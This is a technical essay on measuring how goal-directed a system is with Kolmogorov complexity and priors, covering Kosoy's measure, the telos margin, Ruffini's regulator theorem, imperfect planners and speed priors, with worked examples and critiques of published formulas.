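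She later corrected herself. K is the length of the shortest program, so describing a policy by its goal is useful only if a program can do the planning. The Solomonoff prior is a mixture of computable environments, but no program can compute the mixture. Planning with this prior is also uncomputable, so the optimal policy can be more complex than its goal by any number of bits, or have no program at all.

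### The definition

In the version for unlimited computing power, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a U and a ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g

A policy π′ does at least as well as π if its expected utility, calculated with utilities U and probabilities ζ, is no lower. K(π′) is the length in bits of the shortest program for π′, and K(U) is the number of bits needed to state the goal. ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior over environments. D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures in bits how badly ζ covers the possibilities in ζ₀. For example, if ζ includes ζ₀ with a weight of 1/8, the divergence is at most 3 bits. The remainder, g, is the number of bits by which the simplest policy that does at least as well as π exceeds the total for the goal and the beliefs. A long program that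 performs badly gets no credit for its length, because some short program does at least as well.

If the penalty for the beliefs were K(ζ), g could never exceed c for any prior that a c-bit program can plan against. Kosoy's divergence excludes every computable prior by making its penalty infinite. For any computable ζ, there is a program that always produces whichever of two observations has the lower probability under ζ. That program is one of the environments in ζ₀, but its first n observations have probability at most 2^(−n) under ζ, so the divergence grows without limit.

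When ζ is the Solomonoff prior itself, the charge is zero and g can be arbitrarily large. For some utility functions U, no program achieves the best possible expected utility. Only finitely many policies have programs of 10,000 bits or fewer, so even the best of these falls short of the optimum. Computable policies can approximate any policy, so some longer program does better than all of them. Any program that matches its expected utility needs more than 10,000 bits, so the longer program's policy has a g of at least 10,000 − K(U). If no program can match a policy's expected utility, its g is infinite, and Kosoy calls it perfectly goal-directed.

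The extra bits have to encode facts about the Solomonoff prior that shorter programs can't work out however long they run, such as which programs eventually produce an output. A better search routine isn't enough, because search routines are short. A 2,013-bit program computes the maze robot's policy when the maps are among its inputs, and that program does as well as the policy. The robot's g for the 13-bit goal therefore can't exceed 2,000, the length of its planner.

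A commenter raised this problem on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, in which Kosoy presents a revised version of the measure. The commenter's example is a computable approximation to *AIXI*, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent that maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior. The approximation's precision can be set to an enormous number with a very short description, such as a value of the Ackermann function. The program then optimises its goal extraordinarily well, but it is hardly longer than the goal plus a general routine, so its score is low. Kosoy agreed that the problem was important. She expects the unbounded measure to be only a toy model, and for anything more realistic she would use a measure that also counts computing time.

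### Contrived rewards and contrived priors

The trivial reward for a policy includes a copy of the policy, so K(U) is about equal to K(π). Since g can't exceed K(π) − K(U), the trivial reward gives a score near zero. One commenter doubted that any policy could score much higher, because a few extra instructions turn the trivial reward back into the policy. Kosoy replied that this is true only of the trivial reward, and that other reward functions can be far simpler than the policy. She is correct, because turning a reward for reaching a distant place into a policy requires a planner, and no program can plan perfectly against an uncomputable prior.

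Kosoy's original definition allows cheating by encoding the policy in the prior, although she also held that this was impossible. The divergence penalizes a prior for what it leaves out of ζ₀ but not for what it adds. Suppose a robot follows a list of 1,000 moves, each chosen by two coin tosses (2 bits). Let the prior give a weight of 1/4 to ζ₀ and 3/4 to a world that gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the robot follows the list, and no further reward once it deviates. The penalty for this prior is at most 2 bits.

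If each step's reward counts 0.1% less than the one before, and the total is scaled so that it can't exceed 1, a deviation loses about 0.28 in expectation even at the last of the 1,000 moves. The other quarter of the prior can contribute at most 0.25, so every policy that does as well as the robot must make the same 1,000 moves, which takes about 2,000 bits. If the utility function takes 100 bits, g is about 1,900 for a robot that follows coin tosses.

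The 2023 version closes this gap. It defines

g(π) = the maximum, over U and M, of [K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(U, M)]

M is a universal computer, and its Solomonoff prior represents the system's beliefs. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes U and M. For M's prior to give the world with the coin tosses a higher probability, M has to contain the list of tosses, which adds 2,000 bits to K(U, M) and cancels the gain.

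Kosoy says that changing the computer used to measure complexity changes g by no more than a constant. She contrasts this with a measure by Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. On some computers, the policy with the highest Legg–Hutter score takes the same action forever, because the prior makes every other action likely to lead to an inescapable hell. Whether g is infinite doesn't depend on the computer, since a constant can't make an infinite number finite. For the maze robot, though, the constant can be as large as g itself, because some computers have a planner built in.

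### Does a high score identify the goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. Kosoy conjectured that behaviour reveals them well enough when g is high. Under the conjecture, if two combinations of a utility function and a prior both give a policy a very high g, an optimal policy for either combination is nearly optimal for the other.

A commenter objected that two different utility functions could have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she didn't need to recover the exact function, only to produce behaviour that serves it. Copying the policy is enough if it is already optimal. She hoped for results about policies that are optimal only within some limit on computation, where someone with more computing power could serve the same goal better. But she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, although another version might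 work.

Kosoy's 2023 overview makes the narrower conjecture that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, then near any given course of events the functions differ only in their scale and zero point. A commenter suggested a counterexample from Go. Changing the utility of a strange position that never comes up from −1 to −1.01 doesn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was obviously false as stated. The second function can be zero after any action the policy never takes, whatever the first function's value there. She suggested possible repairs.

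Even if the conjecture were repaired, it would not completely refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because Kosoy's definition, like the goal mixture G, relies on the normative assumption that the system maximises its utility.

### Planners outside the observer's hypotheses

The c-bit ceiling on the goal's lead doesn't apply to a goal mixture that uses the ideal planner for the Solomonoff prior, because every hypothesis in the device mixture D is a program and this planner isn't. But a Solomonoff-style observer's own hypotheses are also all programs, so it can't include such a goal mixture among them and can't fully describe another ideal agent of its own kind.

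Computable devices may still predict an uncomputable system very well. Imagine a machine that goes through an endless list of programs and correctly reports whether each one ever halts. No program can do this for the whole list. To get the first million answers right, however, a device only needs the number of those programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits to specify. It can run all million programs in parallel until that many have stopped, then answer "never" for the rest. For a billion answers, the number takes about 30 bits. The lead of a hypothesis with access to the true answers would therefore grow without limit, but extremely slowly.

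We can also enlarge the class of hypotheses until it contains its own planner. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, did this for agents that must predict each other. A Bayesian agent can learn another agent's policy if its prior gives that policy positive probability, which they call a *grain of truth*. It is hard to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to its own members.

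Leike and colleagues give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Consider the class of policies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. They say that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment.

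Their solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does machine T output 1 on input x with a probability above p?" T may consult the oracle too, so a machine could ask which of its two possible outputs is more likely and then produce the other one. The oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. In this case it gives each answer half the time, so the machine produces each output half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. The oracle's answer is also left open in some cases where T might never produce an output.

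Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a machine with this oracle can compute. They prove that the class contains a weighted mixture of all its environments, and that for each environment in the class, a machine with the oracle can follow an optimal policy. To choose between two actions, the machine asks the oracle which has the higher value, and the oracle may choose at random if they are equal. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but one such oracle is *limit computable*, which means that a program can keep revising its estimates so that they converge to the right answers, although nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are.

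If devices can consult the same oracle, the planner is again a machine of some fixed length c, and the goal's lead over the devices can't exceed c bits. Kosoy's score also becomes finite if we measure complexity using programs with access to the oracle. The optimal policy against the new mixture then takes at most K(U) + c bits, so the simplest equally good policy is at most c bits more complex than the goal. An infinite score is therefore possible only when the programs used to measure complexity can't do the planning that the goal hypothesis assumes.

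Kosoy notes that there are many reflective oracles and that all the agents must use the same one, as if their designs had been centrally coordinated. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which extends the result to any computable game, similarly describes the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. An observer would have to use the same oracle as the system it watches. With a different one, its predicted odds could differ from the system's actual odds whenever two actions are equally good, and those errors would add residual bits.

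### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a forum post, starts from the saying that humans execute adaptations instead of maximising utility. It proposes to measure how much better a purpose describes a system than a procedure does. The *telos* of a system is

telos = behaviour complexity + C − utility complexity

Behaviour complexity is K(π), the length of the shortest program for the policy π, and C is the small extra length needed to turn that program into a trivial reward. Utility complexity is the length of the simplest utility function that makes the behaviour optimal under Solomonoff's probabilities, plus a penalty for ties between optimal behaviours. Without this penalty, a utility function that always returns zero would explain any behaviour, since every behaviour is optimal for it.

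The penalty is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all behaviours optimal for the same utility function, using shorter codes for simpler behaviours. For the zero function, it is nearly the full complexity of the behaviour. In the empty grid, the penalty is about 9,800 bits for the robot that breaks ties by coin toss and only a few bits for one that follows the rule "go across first".

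According to the post, an AI that maximises paperclips has an "unthinkable" telos. Its behaviour is extremely complex because it responds to every obstacle, but its utility function is little more than a program that counts paperclips. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because the goal of giving the right answer is as complex as the procedure for finding it. Humans are somewhere in between.

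The claim about the paperclip maker confuses a huge range of responses with a long program. Let P(U) be the probability that a random program's behaviour is optimal for U. The charge for ties is then K(π) − log₂(1/P(U)). When we put this into the definition, the behaviour's own complexity cancels out:

telos = log₂(1/P(U)) − K(U) + C

If a computable planner of c bits makes paperclips optimally, then that planner followed by the utility function is a program with the right behaviour. A random program therefore has the right behaviour with a probability of at least 2^(−K(U)−c), so the telos is at most c + C. For a 2,000-bit planner, this limit is about 2,000 bits, however many obstacles the machine can overcome. A table of the machine's responses would be astronomically long, but a short program could generate it, just as one could generate Shannon's chess dictionary.

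Kosoy's 2023 overview lists a variant of her main definition whose formula is nearly the same as the telos formula. The variant uses the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the observed one, whereas the telos formula requires policies to be exactly optimal. She left open whether the variant agrees with her main definition up to a constant.

Requiring exact optimality causes another problem. The post considers only computable systems, and there is almost certainly no program that makes paperclips optimally under Solomonoff's probabilities. A real paperclip maker would sometimes miss the best action, so it would not exactly maximise a utility function that counts paperclips. The simplest function it does maximise exactly might be its own trivial reward, which would give it about as little telos as the calculator. Kosoy's measure avoids this problem because a policy only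 has to beat simpler ones.

The calculator also shows how much the intuition depends on computing time. A machine that finds the factors of large numbers has a telos at most slightly higher than the calculator's, because a very short loop can find factors by trying every candidate in turn. The factoring machine still seems more purposeful than one that multiplies, because factors are easy to check but can take a very long time to find.

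One commenter on the post described a system that always moves from state A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and argued that no utility function fits such circular preferences. That is true of functions that depend only on the current state. The post's author replied that a function of the whole history can reward each of these moves. That function is a trivial reward, so it gives the system almost no telos.

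### Compressing outcomes instead of actions

A thermostat makes a room's temperature more predictable. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) measures this kind of success by compressing what happens in the world instead of what the system does. He builds on Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Critics have objected that the theorem's definitions are loose and that its proof doesn't clearly support the slogan.

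Ruffini represents the world W and the regulator R as two deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and produce a record, such as a list of room temperatures. He compares this record with the one that the same world produces when the regulator sends only a constant null signal. The difference is the on/off gap:

Δ = K(record with the regulator off) − K(record with the regulator on)

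R is a good regulator if Δ is above zero. Ruffini says that R contains a model of W if the two programs share information, that is, if describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

His main theorem bounds the probability of each pair of programs, given the record x with the regulator on:

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

Here C is a constant. Under the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit in the joint description of W and R halves the pair's probability. Running W with the regulator off produces a record, so W must be at least about as complex as that record. A large gap therefore requires a complex world, which makes the pair improbable unless the two programs share enough information to shorten their joint description.

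The proof gives a tighter bound with a further factor of 2^(−K(R)), which Ruffini drops to keep the formula simple. R can't share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) can't exceed K(R) by more than a small term. With this factor included, shared information therefore offsets the length of the regulator but doesn't make the pair more probable than one with a very simple regulator.

Ruffini also claims that M(W:R) is very likely to be close to Δ. In his formula, the probability that M(W:R) falls short of Δ by k bits or more is at most a constant times 2^(−k). This claim doesn't follow from the theorem, which limits the probability of each pair but not the number of pairs.

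Suppose a world contains a random string of 1,000 bits and prints it unless the regulator sends a stop signal, in which case the world prints zeros. If the regulator sends the signal, the gap is about 1,000 bits, although the regulator contains no information about the string. If everything except the string takes 60 bits, each such pair of world and regulator has a probability of about 2^(−1,060), as the theorem requires. But there are 2^1,000 possible strings, so these pairs have a total probability of about 2^(−60). The world and regulator in each pair share at most 60 bits, so Ruffini's formula would limit the total to a constant times 2^(−940). With longer strings, the gap grows while the 60 bits stay the same, so no constant can make the formula true.

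Ruffini's appendix contains a similar world, which he uses to show that a simple record doesn't prove that the two programs share information. His version falls silent when it receives a run of zeros. If the null signal is also zero, the world is silent with the regulator off too, so there is no gap. The stop signal above avoids this problem.

Noise-cancelling headphones and a person who unplugs a noisy radio both produce silence. The headphones need to track the sound to cancel it, but the person doesn't need to know what the radio is playing. If the headphones contain a full copy of a 1,000-bit sound, a joint description of the radio and the headphones only has to state the sound once, so that pair is about as probable as the radio and the person. The size of the gap gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

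Ruffini's conclusion holds for a narrower class of worlds. If the record and the world's program together determine the regulator's program, a simple record from a complex regulator requires a lot of shared information. He also considers worlds in which each regulator output produces a different record. In such a world, a regulator whose output is random and unrelated to the world has a probability of at most 2^(1−Δ) of making a typical record Δ bits simpler. These conditions exclude off switches and many useful regulators that get large effects from simple actions.

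Ruffini's own example of a thermostat is one of them. Suppose a thermostat's rule takes 50 bits, and an hourly record shows whether the room is within a degree of 20°C. With the thermostat on, every entry is yes. When it is off, the entries depend on the weather, and a winter's record might take 2,000 bits. The difference between the two records is then about 2,000 bits, but the thermostat can share at most about 50 bits with the world, because it contains no more than that.

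### Does shared information amount to a goal?

Ruffini argues that a regulator with a positive gap acts as if it were an agent with a model, an objective and a planner. The shared information is the model, the gap is the objective, and the planner is the rule that determines the regulator's next output from its history. He admits it is "tautological" that any deterministic regulator has such a rule, and that the regulator doesn't need to contain a separate planner or solve an optimisation problem.

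The objective is not well supported either. Ruffini derives it from the fact that a record which is Δ bits simpler has about 2^Δ times the probability under the Solomonoff prior. This compares the regulator's result with that of doing nothing. To show that the regulator acts as if it were minimising complexity, we would have to compare its result with those of its other options. A regulator that reduces a record from 1,000 bits to 900 has a gap of 100 bits, even if another action would have reduced the record to 10.

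Sharing information isn't enough to have a goal. A photograph of a room shares a great deal of information with the room without pursuing anything. M(W:R) is also symmetrical, so if the regulator contains a model of the world, the world contains an equally informative model of the regulator. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) supports a similarly modest conclusion without measuring shared information. It proves that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having suitable beliefs about its environment. The paper stresses that this interpretation is optional and that the environment in it needn't be the real one.

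Ruffini's objective also can't distinguish goals that produce equally simple records. A thermostat set to 18°C and one set to 25°C both keep the temperature nearly constant, so their gaps are almost the same. An observer who wants to predict when the heater will come on still has to specify the set temperature, which takes the same few bits in a goal hypothesis as in a device hypothesis.

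## What if the system pursues its goal imperfectly?

A robot heading for its charging point may sometimes turn the wrong way. The observer encodes the goal, the map and the planner only once, however long it watches, but each wrong turn adds residual bits. A long enough record can therefore change which hypothesis has the shorter code, even if the robot behaves the same way throughout.

### How many bits an error takes

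In the goal mixture of Orseau and colleagues, the planner errs at an unknown rate ε, with equal weight on all rates from 0 to 1, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong actions. Suppose there are four actions, exactly one of which is best at each step, and the robot makes E errors in T steps. For a given ε, the record has probability (1 − ε)^(T−E) × (ε/3)^E. Averaging over ε gives

P = (1/3)^E / [(T + 1) × C(T, E)]

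where C(T, E) is the number of ways to choose E steps out of T. Taking minus the logarithm turns this into a code length:

residual bits = log₂(T + 1) + log₂ C(T, E) + E × log₂ 3

The first term is the information needed to state how many errors there were, which could be any number from 0 to T. The second covers which steps they occurred at, and the third covers which of the three wrong actions the robot took each time.

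For 1,000 steps with 50 errors, the three terms are 10.0, 282.3 and 79.2 bits, which add up to about 372. Recording the moves without any hypothesis would take 2,000 bits. The goal therefore saves about 1,630 bits on the moves, somewhat less than the 2,013 bits assumed for the goal and planner in the maze. At this error rate, the hypothesis starts to save bits overall after about 1,235 steps, compared with about 1,000 for a robot that never errs.

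Over a long record, the residual settles at 0.37 bits per step, about four-fifths of which comes from the errors. Once the observer has learned the error rate, a correct move adds 0.07 bits and an error adds 5.9.

### When an exact mechanism overtakes the goal

Suppose a device hypothesis takes 2,000 more bits to state than the goal hypothesis but predicts every move, including the errors. After 1,000 steps, the goal hypothesis is ahead by about 1,630 bits. The two are level after about 5,450 steps, and by 10,000 steps the device hypothesis leads by more than 1,600 bits.

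The observer's opinion changes suddenly. Each particular wrong move has a probability of 1/60 under the noisy-goal hypothesis and 1 under the mechanism, so each error multiplies the odds in favour of the mechanism by 60. If the odds are even, two more errors make the mechanism over 3,600 times as probable as the noisy goal.

The break-even point depends on the error rate, as these figures for the same 2,000-bit difference show:

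| Error rate | Residual bits per step | Steps to break even | Errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.013 | 153,000 | 150 |
| 1% | 0.097 | 20,600 | 210 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 5,450 | 270 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 3,180 | 320 |
| 25% | 1.21 | 1,650 | 410 |

A rare error is more surprising than a common one, so it takes more bits to record. At an error rate of 0.1%, recording about 150 errors takes as many bits as the longer mechanism would add, while at 25% the number is about 410. The balloon trials had at most 100 steps each, far too few to reach either number.

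If the system is deterministic and computable, some fixed-length program predicts it exactly. A noisy goal hypothesis therefore eventually loses to that program if the errors continue at a steady rate, but it needn't lose if the robot learns to stop making them. Fifty errors in the first 1,000 steps and none afterwards leave a residual of about 372 bits, plus a few more to say when the errors stopped, which is too little to offset the mechanism's 2,000 bits. The mechanism has even less to gain if the robot is exactly optimal from the start.

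### Random errors and systematic errors

More data doesn't help a mechanism predict truly random errors. If each move has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, no program can average fewer than 0.37 bits per step in the long run. As with the sticking wheel, listing the errors so far would take about as many bits as it saved.

The same is true of errors whose causes lie outside the record. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on specks of dust that its sensors don't detect. A program could predict the slips from the position of every speck, but it would have to state those positions. If the slips follow no pattern in the robot's inputs, stating the positions takes at least as many bits as listing the slips.

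Errors can also look random without being random. Programmers often make a simulated agent occasionally choose a wrong action by using a pseudo-random generator, a short program that turns a starting number, or seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the generator and 256 to describe its seed. No practical observer could try all 2^256 possible seeds, so the errors would look random to them for ever. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and find the right one. With a 5% error rate, adding the generator and seed to the goal hypothesis gives a shorter total description than treating the errors as random after about 3,400 steps, and the observer can then predict every later error.

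So whether errors look random depends partly on the observer, and one with unlimited computing power can find patterns in more of them. This is evidence against the noisy goal hypothesis, but not necessarily against the goal itself, because the program with the generator still contains the goal and the planner.

### Adding the errors to the planner

Most research on inferring goals treats mistakes as random. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that the usual models add noise only to the choice of actions, which misses higher-level mistakes, such as pursuing a mistaken goal or plan. Someone who goes out without their keys may carry out each movement perfectly. A model that adds noise only to actions has to treat the whole outing as a series of slips, while a model that allows false beliefs can explain it with a single false belief about the keys.

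Suppose the robot's map of the maze shows a wall in a cell that is actually open, so the robot takes a detour whenever its best route would pass through that cell. The observer can add this false wall to the world model using about 15 bits, which makes the total description shorter after three errors of 5.9 bits each. A device hypothesis could instead use the correct map and list the cells where the robot goes the wrong way. If the false wall changes the robot's move in 40 of the maze's 10,000 cells, this list takes over 400 bits.

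A limit on planning works in the same way. Suppose 5% of the robot's moves are wrong because it looks only ten moves ahead and sometimes enters a dead end. Adding this limit and a rule for comparing the cells within reach might lengthen the planner by 100 bits. This version becomes shorter than the noisy goal after about 260 steps. It stays 1,900 bits shorter than the mechanism that needs 2,000 extra bits, because both predict every move.

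The program with the ten-move limit is a goal hypothesis, since it consists of a goal, a map and a planner. It may also describe the mechanism accurately, if the robot's own software searches ten moves ahead. The observer can therefore replace a noisy goal explanation with an exact description of the mechanism that still includes the goal.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that pursue their goals imperfectly in a human-like way. They use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. One such agent, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another, Beth, has similar preferences but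 foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café.

Both journeys make sense if the planner has this bias, and otherwise have to be treated as partly mistaken. The programs for Alice and Beth differ in only one argument of one function, which sets the delay used when simulating a later choice. Alice's version discounts from the present moment, while Beth's resets the delay to zero, as it will be when the time comes.

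In another example, an agent chooses a doughnut shop on two occasions and the café on a third. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. Without the bias, the model infers a preference for doughnuts, must attribute one of the choices to noise, and predicts future choices less precisely. Including the bias lengthens the planner's code by a fixed number of bits, whereas the vaguer predictions without it add residual bits for every later choice.

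A limit on memory, like that of the driver who forgets which exits they have passed, can also be stated briefly. An observer with unlimited computing power can search every policy within the limit, so "the best policy with eight memory states" takes hardly more bits to state than "the best policy". Such limits won't capture every kind of error. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a system's pattern of delays and errors would require a description of how it processes information, which their framework lacks.

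An observer could add any number of corrections, but if each new error needs its own, the planner grows as fast as the residual would have. It then becomes one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planners, with the whole policy written into it. A correction helps only if describing it takes fewer bits than listing the errors it predicts.

### Changes of goal

Each change of goal also adds to the code length. Under the switching rule that Orseau and colleagues used for the triangle that changed goals midway, a change at step t adds about log₂(t + 1) + log₂ N bits, where N is the number of possible goals. With four goals, a change at step 500 adds about 11 bits, slightly less than two errors add at a 5% error rate, so two or three moves that make sense only for a different goal are enough to justify assuming a change.

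Changes of goal that follow a rule can take far fewer bits to describe. Suppose the robot patrols the maze until its battery falls below 20%, then heads for the charging point. If the battery level is among its inputs, one rule replaces the whole list of changes, and the description stops growing. Each change that follows no rule adds more bits, as random errors do.

### Human behaviour

People's mistakes are partly systematic, and some of the corrections for them are short. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play variants of tic-tac-toe, almost all of which were new to them. They tested three models on the 9,892 moves. The first looks one step ahead and scores each move by how far it advances the player's own goal or blocks the opponent's. The second searches about five moves deep and evaluates positions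 in a more sophisticated way, and the third moves at random.

The one-step planner predicted the moves best. Its average log-likelihood per move was 0.51 higher than the deeper planner's and 0.68 higher than that of random play. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, encoding the moves with the one-step planner takes about 9,700 fewer bits than with random play, while the deeper planner saves only about 2,400. Both planners pursue the same goal, so most of the saving depends on having the right kind of planner. The one-step planner is still an incomplete account, because it predicted moves less well in games where the first player to complete a line loses, and deeper search predicted them comparatively well towards the end of games.

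Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, tried to find out how much of the remaining error is predictable. They had over 10 million games of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, and a planning model they had already tested extensively. The model searches ahead but prunes unpromising moves, overlooks some features of the board and adds noise to its evaluations. Most positions beyond the opening came up only once, so a wrong prediction might be either a flaw in the model or a random slip by the player. To separate the two, they trained a large neural network on the same games, because any errors it could predict had to be systematic.

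The planner's average loss was 2.17 per move and the network's was 1.87. The network saves about 0.43 bits per move, so at least that much of the planner's residual was systematic. The researchers examined the positions where the two disagreed most and found that people like to open in the corners, especially the upper left. They also found that the planner sometimes pruned moves that would have blocked an immediate loss, which people rarely overlook. Correcting both saved about 0.045 bits per move. If the corrections take 200 bits, the savings exceed that after about 4,500 moves, but the corrections close only a tenth of the gap to the network. A third correction, which gave value to lines that no longer had room for four pieces, brought no further improvement.

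Closing the rest of the gap may take many more corrections. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay. To predict that shift, an account of human bias must include the size of the effect for each kind of goods and each person. They compare the problem to social skills, which feel simple to people but are very hard to write down as an algorithm.

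This is a convincing reason to expect a long account, but it doesn't put goal hypotheses at a disadvantage. If an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, any hypothesis that predicts the price exactly must include that effect, whether or not it mentions a goal. A goal hypothesis may add a judgement about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Paul Christiano observes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that modelling people's decisions doesn't tell us how to separate the good part from the bad. If the separation makes no difference to the predictions, an observer who judges hypotheses by their length in bits has no reason to include it.

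Short rules are a more serious rival to goal explanations of everyday behaviour. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write small programs that might explain a person's behaviour in a grid world. They weighted the programs by Bayes's rule, using the same kind of error rate as Orseau and colleagues. The programs predicted people's next moves better than a method that infers goals and beliefs, and about as well as human observers did. But the players were told to act out ten scripts, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", which suits a method that looks for scripts. Human observers were still much better at predicting players' moves on some tasks, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The programs may also contain search routines, so their success doesn't show that goals are unnecessary.

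Even when an exact mechanism describes behaviour in fewer bits than a noisy goal does, the goal may account for most of the mechanism's saving. Over 10,000 steps with 5% errors, the robot's goal reduces a 20,000-bit record to about 3,660 residual bits. Any corrections to the goal's predictions can save at most those 3,660 bits, less than a quarter of the roughly 16,340 bits the goal already saves.

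The four-in-a-row data suggest a similar proportion for people. Players typically had somewhat fewer than 30 free squares, so random guessing would have a loss of about 3.3 per move. The planner reduces this to 2.17 and the network reduces it to 1.87, so the planner captures roughly four-fifths of the regularity that the network captures.

Some of that credit belongs to other parts of the planner, such as its preference for the centre of the board, which the observer could describe in a device hypothesis without mentioning a goal. The goal's share also depends on which regularities the observer describes first. A rule like "play next to your own pieces" would predict many of the same moves, so adding the goal afterwards would save fewer bits.

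## What changes if running time is charged for?

Unlimited computing power helps goal hypotheses because a brute-force planner is a short program, and its slowness doesn't matter to an observer who counts only program length in bits. But it also limits their lead over device hypotheses, because a device can contain the same planner for c extra bits, where c is the interpreter constant. If running time counts as well as length, slow planning is penalised. The consequences depend on how steeply the penalty rises with time, and on whether it applies to goals as well as devices.

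### One bit for every doubling

The computer scientist Leonid Levin measured the cost of a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write the *Levin cost* of a string x as

Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs that print x, of [length in bits + log₂(number of steps)]

Doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its complexity, so a billion steps add about 30 bits and a trillion add about 40. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a harsher measure, which adds one bit for every step. A billion steps then add a billion bits, and a program that lists a robot's moves nearly always has lower complexity than one that computes them.

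The logarithm makes sense for an observer who has to find programs by trying them. Filan and colleagues describe a search that, in phase i, runs every program of n bits for 2^(i−n) steps, so shorter programs get more time. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and a program finishes by phase i exactly when its Levin cost is at most i. The Levin cost is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time it takes to find the program and run it.

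Jürgen Schmidhuber built a prior from the same phases by giving each phase half the weight of the one before. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* bases this *speed prior* on the postulate that the total probability of all strings that take more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues show that the prior gives an n-bit program that runs for t steps a weight of about 2^(−2n)/t. They propose a variant with a weight of 2^(−n)/t, which is 2 to the power of minus the program's Levin cost. Schmidhuber's version counts each bit of the program twice, which matters for goals.

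Both priors favour efficient planners. The robot that discounts later rewards by 1% per step had to compare about 10^414 sequences of moves, which adds about 1,375 bits to its Levin cost. A planner that works backward through the maze and stores one value per cell needs about 28 million updates, which add only 25 bits. The second planner has the lower Levin cost if the code for storing values takes fewer than 1,350 extra bits.

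An observer with a speed prior still needs enormous computing power. Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's prior can be computed in exponential time and their own variant in doubly exponential time, and that neither can be computed in polynomial time. The observer also still learns well. If the first n symbols of a deterministic sequence can be computed in polynomial time, an observer using the variant makes errors that grow in number no faster than log n. Filan and colleagues prove no such guarantee for sequences that take exponential time.

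### The cost of searching chess exhaustively

Measured by its logarithm, the running time of an exhaustive search in chess adds only about 409 bits. Shannon's estimate of 10^120 lines of play accounts for 399 of these, and the other 10 come from assuming that each line takes 1,000 instructions to play out and score. The goal, rules and planner themselves take about 6,200 bits, going by the size of existing chess programs.

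Shannon called his estimate conservative because it assumes 40 moves by each player, whereas a perfect planner has to continue to checkmate or a draw. The fifty-move rule allows games of more than 5,000 moves. At 30 legal moves per turn, following all lines of that length separately would take about 49,000 bits of time. The planner can avoid this by storing the value of each position it works out. With 10^43 positions, 100 settings of the fifty-move counter, 30 moves from each position and 1,000 instructions per move, the search takes about 3 × 10^49 steps, or 164 bits.

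The alternative is a player that doesn't search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network of 270 million parameters on 10 million human games in which the chess engine Stockfish 16 had scored every legal move. The network estimates the value of each legal move, and the player picks the move with the highest estimate. It reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people on the website Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer network, BT4, that also reaches grandmaster level without search.

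The table counts only one bit per parameter, which is generous to the network, and allows 300 bits of extra code for storing positions.

| Way of playing strong chess | Program length (bits) | Steps per move | Cost of the time (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search of 40-move games | 6,200 | 10^123 | 409 |
| Exhaustive search that stores positions | 6,500 | 3 × 10^49 | 164 |
| Network of 270 million parameters | 270,000,000 | 10^12 | 40 |

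When the logarithm of running time is added to program length, exhaustive search still explains strong play in far fewer bits than the network does. The network's speed saves a few hundred bits at most, while its weights add hundreds of millions.

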